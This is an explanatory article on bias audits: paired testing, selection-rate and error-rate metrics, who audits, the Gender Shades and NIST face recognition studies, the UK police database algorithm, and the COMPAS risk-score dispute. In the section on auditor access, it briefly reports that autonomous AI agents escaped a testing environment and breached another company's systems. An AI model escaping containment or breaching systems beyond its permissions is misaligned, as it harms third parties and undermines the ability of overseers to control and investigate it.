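# Bias auditing of deployed machine-learning systems: who audits, why audits are required, and what they aim to reveal

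## What a bias audit is and who carries it out

A bias audit is an examination of whether some groups of people fare worse than others under an automated system. The system might rank job applicants, pick out welfare claims for investigation, recognise faces or answer questions in a chat window. An auditor feeds it a chosen set of inputs, such as job applications, and records the outputs. If the system is already in use, the auditor can use records of past decisions instead. The auditor then sorts the cases by group, usually by race or sex, compares the results, and judges the difference against a standard, which may come from a law, the company's own claims or a convention among researchers.

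*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and clearly stated expectations of it. An impact assessment is a more open-ended study of what happens once an organisation deploys the system. The audit's narrower scope is a limitation. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), a methodology written for European data protection authorities, points out that an audit starts from a system that already exists, so auditors don't have to ask whether it should exist.

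The textbook case of bias is a hiring tool that advances men and passes over women with the same qualifications. Auditors look for unreliable or unsafe behaviour in much the same way as they look for bias. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one such audit. Metaxa's group compiled the abortion law of every US state, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that people might ask about it, and checked the answers against the law. On average, about 78% of the answers were right, but the figure was 44% for North Dakota and 99% for Vermont. Accuracy was lower for states with more restrictions, where people face more legal risk.

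Auditors also look for privacy leakage, which occurs when a model's outputs reveal information about the people in its training data. For instance, a chatbot trained on old emails might complete the opening line of a message with the sender's real phone number. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders can extract training data through ordinary queries, and auditors can measure leakage by trying to do the same.

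Much of the demand for audits arises because the people affected by a system cannot see how it treats others. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool knows only her own result, which could have many causes, so discrimination shows up only when somebody compares many cases. Outsiders who made such comparisons have found harms that developers had missed. Raji and colleagues credit them with successful lawsuits, voluntary moratoriums, and the recall or redesign of deployed systems. They also note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition products for years but did not measure differences between demographic groups until outside researchers had done so. Some laws now require audits or similar assessments, and Goyal and colleagues cite recent ones in New York City, California and the European Union.

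### Paired tests of landlords and employers

The method comes from tests for racial discrimination in housing. In November 1953 and March 1954, the Committee on Civil Rights in East Manhattan sent testers to 27 real estate firms. A Black tester or couple asked a broker for a certain type of apartment. After they left, a white tester made an identical request at the same office. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the firms. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, found no earlier published housing audit, though the committee had tested restaurants in a similar way as early as 1950.

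Researchers later standardised the procedure. They recruit and train testers who could pass for typical home seekers, and draw a random sample of advertised homes. For each advertisement, they match a white tester with one from a minority group and assign both an income and a household that qualify them for the home. The two testers contact the agent separately, in random order in most studies, and make the same enquiries. Afterwards, each independently records what the agent said and which homes the agent showed.

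Since the two testers are alike on paper, a consistent difference in treatment suggests that race is the cause. A difference in one test may be luck, because the agent might have let the flat between the two visits. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which has sponsored four national studies since 1977, therefore emphasises a net measure, the share of tests in which the agent favoured the white tester minus the share in which the agent favoured the minority tester. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) reports results from 8,047 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In the rental market, white testers were 9 percentage points more likely than Black testers to be told about more available homes.

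Researchers cannot randomly assign a person's race, and two human testers always differ in something else, but researchers can randomly assign names that suggest race to written résumés. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Chicago and Boston with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, half under names common among Black Americans and half under white-sounding names. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* (2003), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, applicants with white names sent about 10 résumés for each callback and applicants with Black names about 15. Random assignment makes the cause of this gap much clearer than it would be in a test with live actors, but the result is narrower because it covers only callbacks, not job offers or wages.

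Paired tests of either kind cannot detect the harm a rule does to a group when the rule is applied to everyone alike. Suppose a warehouse turns away everyone shorter than 175 centimetres. A man and a woman who are both 170 centimetres tall get the same answer, so a paired test finds nothing, yet the rule excludes most women. US lawyers use the terms adverse impact and disparate impact for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group, meaning one that the law shields from discrimination. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* adds the condition that business necessity does not justify the practice, and explains that testing cannot detect it because the firm applies the policy uniformly. Finding it requires comparing outcomes across whole groups. Software also applies its rules uniformly, which is one reason so many software audits compare outcome rates between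 groups.

### The move to online platforms

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms the way earlier researchers had tested landlords. Their opening case was SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM. American's employees had learned that users tended to choose the first flight listed, and the company put its own flights there, often ahead of shorter and cheaper ones. Rival airlines gathered data on the pattern, as Metaxa recounts in the Penn Engineering interview, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983. American's president told Congress that the preferential display was the whole point of creating the system. In 1984 the Board ordered reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

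Sandvig and colleagues argued that disclosing code would help less with a modern platform. Discrimination can arise from the combination of a program and a particular set of data, without any line of code that tells the program to reject applicants who are not white, so someone who reads only the code will miss it. They pointed to the discussion site Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did, and made progress by running data through it.

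Reading code was one of five audit designs the paper compared. An auditor could also survey users about what a platform showed them, but memory is unreliable and a survey cannot isolate causes. Scraping, in which a script sends many requests and stores the results, also lacks random assignment. "Sock puppet" accounts, invented users who differ in one chosen trait, come closest to the classic paired test. Both scraping and sock puppets risked breaking the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which criminalises unauthorised access to a computer. The paper favoured recruiting large numbers of real people as testers, because a person paid to act like a program probably breaks no law, even if the program itself might.

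Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was in a city, so no single landlord mattered much. Researchers who audit a search engine accuse one company, and Sandvig and colleagues expected organised opposition. Tests of employers have since become large enough to single out companies as well. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by an average of 2.1 percentage points. They attributed nearly half of the lost contacts to the fifth of firms that discriminated most, and identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a statistical method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%.

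### How auditors compare groups

New York City requires bias audits for hiring tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains these audits with an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, which is 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

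US enforcement agencies generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If it had selected one fewer woman, 39, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. A single applicant should not decide the result. The four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

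An auditor can also subtract. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of a given output, here 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. In symbols,

gap = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |,

where f(x) is the system's output for person x, A marks which of the two groups the person belongs to, and E stands for the average. Ratio and gap can give quite different impressions. If the tool had selected only 5 men and 4 women, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, while the gap would shrink to 0.01.

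Neither number is adjusted for chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 could easily appear even if the tool treats men and women alike. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.02, and the same gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Selection rates also don't measure whether the decisions were correct. Error rates are more informative when an auditor can establish the truth about each case. The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who should not have been flagged. The table shows an invented system that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, with 1,000 claims from each of two groups.

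| Group | Honest claims | Honest claims flagged | False positive rate | Fraudulent claims | Fraudulent claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 90/900 = 10% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 800 | 160 | 160/800 = 20% | 200 | 140 |

An honest claimant in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest claimant in group A. The agency running the system could answer that flags are almost equally accurate in both groups, since 70 of the 160 flags in group A are correct (44%) and 140 of the 300 in group B (47%). Both statements are true, so whether the system fails the audit depends on which measure the auditor uses, and it is better to choose the measure before anyone sees the results. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, whose developer and critics reached opposite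 verdicts by applying different definitions of fairness.

In practice, an auditor can fill in such a table only if somebody has checked the claims that the system did not flag, and agencies seldom have a reason to do that.

### Who does the auditing

Auditors differ in their relation to the auditee, the company or public body whose system they examine. In a first-party audit, the auditee's own staff examine the system. They can usually see everything, including the training data, and can find faults before release, but they work for the organisation that their findings might embarrass. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to the company's product plans. Internal teams also tend to favour questions that are easy to measure or that worry customers and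 regulators. For example, a firm that sells software to the police will naturally listen to the police, even if people in the policed neighbourhood would ask different questions.

Hired auditors carry out second-party audits. They range from specialist firms to the big accounting companies, and they commonly get partial access under a contract. They keep some distance from the developer, but the client selects them, pays them and may control what they publish. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) warns of "audit washing", in which an auditor caters to the client's interests. Proposed remedies in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) include banning auditors from selling the client other services and having government select the auditor.

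Third-party auditors, such as academics, journalists, campaign groups and regulators, are independent of the organization they audit. They can investigate questions it would rather avoid and publish answers it dislikes. But most can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs, and they may face legal threats even for that. Regulators can often demand more information than researchers can, but they may lack the staff to use it. A 2022 bill in the US Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to help address this.

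Researchers classify audits differently. When Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, Raji and colleagues counted the work as a third-party audit, but under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* it would be second-party because the auditor was under contract to Facebook. People in the field also disagree about whether a test done without the company's cooperation is an audit at all. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* limits assurance audits to outsiders with formal access, whereas Metaxa treats testing from outside, without consent, as the typical case. Knowing who chose the auditor, who paid, and who decided what to publish is more useful for judging a particular audit than knowing its label.

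### What auditors get to see

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and analyse the outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes this from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the probabilities behind an answer, and from white-box access, which gives access to the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers set during training) and all its internal activity. Access to source code, training data and the company's own test results is a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access, which an auditor may have with or without the other kinds. Companies resist the deeper levels because they fear exposing trade secrets and personal data.

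Deeper access to a model may matter less for measuring bias than auditors and companies tend to assume. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, and measured each one's demographic parity gap, the difference between its average outputs for two groups. They then trained a second program to act as the auditor and estimate the gap from 4 to 100 queries, and varied how much of each classifier it could see. Using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing program was reasonably large, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These were toy models with five input variables each, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. But the same reasoning probably applies there: the gap is calculated entirely from outputs, so the main limit is how many outputs the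 auditor can collect.

All of this assumes the outputs are genuine. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions detected the substitution no better than chance, however many queries it made. Detection improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a real case of a company engineering its test results.

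Outsiders mostly get whatever access the developer chooses to give. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report.

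## Face recognition, tested by researchers and by governments

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is probably the best-known bias audit of commercial software. The researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Each product classified the face in a photograph as male or female. The researchers had only black-box access, which did not require the companies' cooperation because any customer could send photographs to the services. But they needed a better set of photographs than the ones then in use.

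Light-skinned people made up about 80% of one common test set and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that had elected many women. They labelled each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. They classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point classification from dermatology, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each label. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different.

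The table gives the percentage of people whose sex each product got wrong in 2017.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's product had an average error rate of 6.3%, which concealed a rate of 20.8% for darker-skinned women. An average weights each group by its share of the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits, so their errors contributed 0.21 × 20.8, or about 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points. If darker-skinned women and men had each made up 5% of the set, with lighter-skinned women and men sharing the rest equally, the same product would have appeared more accurate, with an average error rate of 2.1%.

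Splitting the results by one trait at a time shows only part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, both far below its rate for darker-skinned women. Researchers call error rates for such combinations of traits intersectional error rates. Face++ is the clearest case for calculating them, since it did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men but misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Combining traits makes each sample smaller. The set had about 270 darker-skinned women, which is plenty to detect gaps this large but too few to detect a difference of one or two points.

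### Companies that the audit named, and two that it did not

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, six months after the first results came out, and reported it in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They sent the same portraits to the three original companies and two others, Amazon and Kairos.

All three named companies had released new versions of their products. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named in 2018, performed about as badly as the named companies had in 2017. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

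This is good evidence that publicity leads to repairs, though the comparison isn't an experiment. Nobody had run the portraits through Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so those products may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies also knew what the test looked like, and a product can improve on well-lit portraits of politicians without improving as much on other photographs. Even so, Amazon and Kairos could have read *Gender Shades* and run a similar test on themselves, and if they did, they had not fixed the problem by August.

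Amazon objected that the researchers had tested facial analysis, a different task from the facial recognition it was then selling to police. Facial analysis software that guesses a person's sex sorts a face into one of two categories without identifying the person. Recognition software compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. A product could be bad at one task and good at the other, so *Gender Shades* does not show how often a police search returns the wrong name.

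### How a face match works

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score for any two lists. At a passport gate, it compares the traveller's face only with the photograph in the passport. In a police search, it compares the probe, a photograph of an unknown person, with every face in a database and returns the most similar ones as candidates.

Someone has to set the match threshold, the lowest score at which the software reports a match. If the threshold is low, the software will almost always report the right person when that person is in the database, but it will also report strangers who look similar. If it is high, the software will leave out most of those strangers but also some correct matches, especially where the probe is blurred or the database photograph is old. A threshold can eliminate both kinds of error only if the scores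 for correct pairs and for strangers don't overlap.

Using the same threshold for everyone can produce unequal rates of false matches, because software may give higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from some groups than from others. If it distinguishes between Black women less well than between white men, two different Black women will score above any given threshold more often than two different white men.

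### The US government's tests

Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka measured this at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). NIST tested 189 algorithms, submitted voluntarily by 99 developers, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The developers could not have supplied these images, which came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

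In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Women had more false matches than men. Missed matches differed much less between groups, usually by less than a factor of three. Algorithms from Asian developers mostly lacked the large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, although NIST did not test this. In one-to-many searches of mugshots, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, but some algorithms showed little difference between groups, and these were also among the most accurate.

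NIST has kept testing new algorithms, and the best are now far more accurate than those of 2019, but large relative gaps between groups remain. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face comparison software, cites an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists of the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false matches were 358 times as common among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. A ratio between the worst and best of many groups will always look dramatic, and it doesn't show how often either error happens. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800. That could be tolerable at a passport gate, but a police search compares one image with millions of faces, so even a low error rate can produce many false matches.

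### The algorithm on Britain's police database

UK police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs through the Police National Database. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the search algorithm from the German company Cognitec and later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test it. The laboratory was a hired auditor, but it had its own scientific reputation.

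The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The pictures of each volunteer included a custody-style portrait, selfies, and smartphone photographs taken indoors and outdoors. The test database held about 180,000 real custody images, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

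The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer's portrait was in the database. With no threshold, the correct person came first in all but three. It then ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's portrait left out, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. The false positive rate in the table is the percentage of these searches that returned at least one candidate. The last row comes from the first set of searches.

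| Group | Threshold 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.0 | 1.2 | 9.9 | 38.5 | 71.6 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 26.8 |
| Asian women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 48.0 |
| Asian men | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 15.8 | 38.6 |
| White women | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
| White men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Everyone | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 32.6 |
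| Correct person found, everyone | 91.9 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

As in *Gender Shades*, the combination of traits matters more than either alone. At 0.80 the rate is 5.5% for Black people as a whole, but 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rate is also higher for volunteers in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

News reports said that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is correct at a threshold of 0.80, but it depends on about one false match in roughly 800 searches for white women, a rate of 0.1%. One more would have halved the ratio. The rate for Black women is also uncertain because only 60 took part, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. At a threshold of 0.70 the ratio falls to about 5, but Black women are clearly worse off because the gap between the two rates grows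 from 10 percentage points to 57.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the algorithm then found the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and only 86.9% for Black volunteers. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these photographs, because the false positive rates were too low for the laboratory to establish a difference between groups and the algorithm still found 97.4% of the people it should have found.

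The volunteers' faces were large, in focus and mostly turned to the camera, whereas police often search with stills from security cameras. The real database also does not contain equal numbers of each group, and it is about 100 times as large as the test database, so any face searched has many more strangers to resemble. The rates in the table are therefore sound for comparing groups under controlled conditions, but they are a poor estimate of how often a real search returns the wrong person.

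A false match usually harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the probe photograph. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the top false candidates but only about 1% of the arrests in the calculation, while white men made up 29% of the candidates and 69% of the arrests. The laboratory pointed out that the mix of people police search for can affect the candidate list more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of the totals, but the comparison with arrests shows that the algorithm still shifts considerable risk between groups.

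### What the police did with the result

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey used internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council to reconstruct what followed. The council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

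That drop is far larger than expected from the tests, in which the algorithm lost fewer than two correct matches in every hundred when the threshold rose from 0.80 to 0.85. There are two likely reasons. Many of the lost candidates may have been false matches, in which case the forces were complaining about losing bad leads. Or many may have been the right people, with low scores because the camera footage was poor, in which case the higher threshold left real suspects unidentified. It is impossible to tell from the 56% and 14% figures which is right. The police could have found out by running searches at both settings on a sample of solved cases, where they knew who was in the photograph.

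Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell the journalists which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the setting used by police, the algorithm would return the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. But the summary also describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which seems inconsistent with a problem at the normal setting.

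Few people outside the police and the ministry could challenge the decision, because they did not know about it. The audit was competent and its results were clear, but the client controlled when anyone else saw them. A government statement carried in Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers heard of the bias in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published an updated version of the report on 4 December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had been in regular contact with the Home Office throughout. But in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before, which she called disappointing.

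### Officers as a safeguard

The main defence of the system is that people make the decisions. According to the Home Office, a trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must then look for other evidence before they act. A match counts as intelligence, not proof. On this view, an officer can rule out a false candidate in a few minutes, and a low threshold is sensible because a missed match could leave a violent offender free.

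The argument has some merit, because the laboratory tested the algorithm without human review, so its false positive rates are not rates of wrongful suspicion. But human review is difficult because the software picks out the most similar faces among 19 million, so the strangers an officer sees are those most likely to fool a person as well. If false candidates are more common for Black women, officers also need to reject more of those candidates to produce equal outcomes.

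There was little evidence of how well the checks worked when the test came out. Internal documents seen by Wilding and Boffey recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. The criminal justice writer Russell Webster notes that in January 2026 police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved a retrospective search. By then, the Home Office had asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine forces' use of the technology, including whether the bias had affected anyone.

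The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp's summary, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. In some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match without checking it enough. Forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

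These findings weaken the police argument considerably, because the defence of a low threshold depends on officers making the checks reliably. They don't show that most officers skipped the checks. The gaps in the records matter as much, because without a record of why someone became a suspect, neither the police nor an inspector can count the people whom a false match harmed. The absence of reported wrongful arrests in 2025 therefore meant little. The 74% figure is also far above the 14% that forces saw under the stricter setting. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but police seem unlikely to have returned to that setting.

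The data protection regulator audited a sample of police forces in England and Wales on their use of face recognition and published its report in August 2026. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes compliance as mixed.

### A new algorithm and a new watchdog

The Home Office's technical remedy is to replace the algorithm with one from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of the replacement with the same volunteers. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981, on a scale specific to this product, the new algorithm found the correct person every time and returned no false matches for any group. This is a large improvement over the old algorithm, which had no setting that avoided both kinds of error.

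Outside that range, differences reappeared. At a much higher threshold, the algorithm found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. At a lower one, false matches varied with age, though the laboratory reported no significant difference by race or sex. The laboratory had earlier found that results also depended on settings in a system NEC made for London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Black people had significantly more false matches than Asian or white people at that system's lower thresholds.

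The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) calls the new algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test shows only that the laboratory found no errors within one range of settings, on clear photographs of 401 people. A perfect score means the test was too easy to show where the algorithm begins to fail, and stills from security cameras would have been more informative. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises monitoring in use and adds that police can consider changing the settings as a matter of operational policy. Police made such a change in 2024.

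The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operational use early in 2026. By November 2026 the department expected police forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced an independent watchdog for police use of face recognition and similar technologies. Under the plan, police technologies must be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race, and forces will have to follow a statutory code of practice. If a force fails to comply, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the new body will replace existing oversight posts, check whether forces comply and be able to enforce the rules. An injunction would be a much stronger response than a regulator's statement of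 disappointment, but the watchdog can act on a test only if it receives the results.

William Webster, who holds one of the existing oversight posts as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also listed what it left out: who will judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, how national technical standards will emerge, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. Those standards could settle who chooses the match threshold, and on what evidence. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

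## Risk scores in courts and hospitals

A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, such as a new crime or a costly illness, so auditors cannot check it immediately. They can do so with face recognition because they know who is in each test photograph. To audit a risk score, they have to find old scores, look up what happened to the people scored, and decide which record counts as the outcome. Two American audits, one of a score for criminal defendants and one of a score for hospital patients, show how much the findings depend on that decision.

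### Reporters join scores to court records

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a set of risk scores sold by Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter the jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

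Northpointe does not publish its calculations. It gave reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the basics of the formula but withheld the rest as proprietary. The reporters also could not run invented defendants through the software, so they studied scores that the county had already given to real people. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes their method. They used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 from the sheriff's office, and kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial.

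To find out whether these people reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the court clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. Some records contained misspelt names or wrong dates, and when the reporters checked 400 random cases, they found an error rate of 3.75%. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, because Northpointe's guide gives two years as the period its score covers. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing.

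The main comparison between Black and white defendants used the 7,214 people with at least two years of records and treated medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
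| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Higher-risk scores followed by rearrest | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the software had scored as low risk. Both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been scored as low risk.

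The choice of cutoff doesn't explain the result. Some critics thought a score of 5 was too low to count as high risk, but the reporters had also run the comparison with only scores of 8 to 10, and the relative gap grew. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to have a high score. Criminal history doesn't fully explain the result either, since Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score in a regression that held prior offences, age, sex and later rearrest constant.

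### The developer's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias. The company argued that the reporters had chosen statistics that did not account for the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffended, and that its scores were equally accurate for both groups.

The last row of the table is the company's best evidence. A higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants. Statisticians call equality on this measure predictive parity. Calibration is a closely related condition that applies to every value of the score instead of to everyone above a cutoff. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as

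P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = w) for every score s,

where Y = 1 means that the person reoffends, S is the score, and R is the person's race, Black (b) or white (w). In plain terms, a 7 should mean the same risk whoever receives it. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cutoffs people were arguing about.

Calibration matters because a judge who knew that the same score meant different risks for different races would have a reason to treat it differently depending on race, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out. Suppose, for example, that 60% of white defendants who scored 7 went on to reoffend, but only 40% of Black defendants with that score did.

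The reporters and the company used the same data but different denominators, as in the earlier benefit claims example. A defendant who won't reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate. A judge knows the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend, so the share of defendants with higher-risk scores who are later rearrested is more useful in court.

### Why both could be right

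The two measures are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score flags as high risk.
- p is the base rate, the share of the whole group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups.
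- TPR is the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. It equals one minus the false negative rate.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

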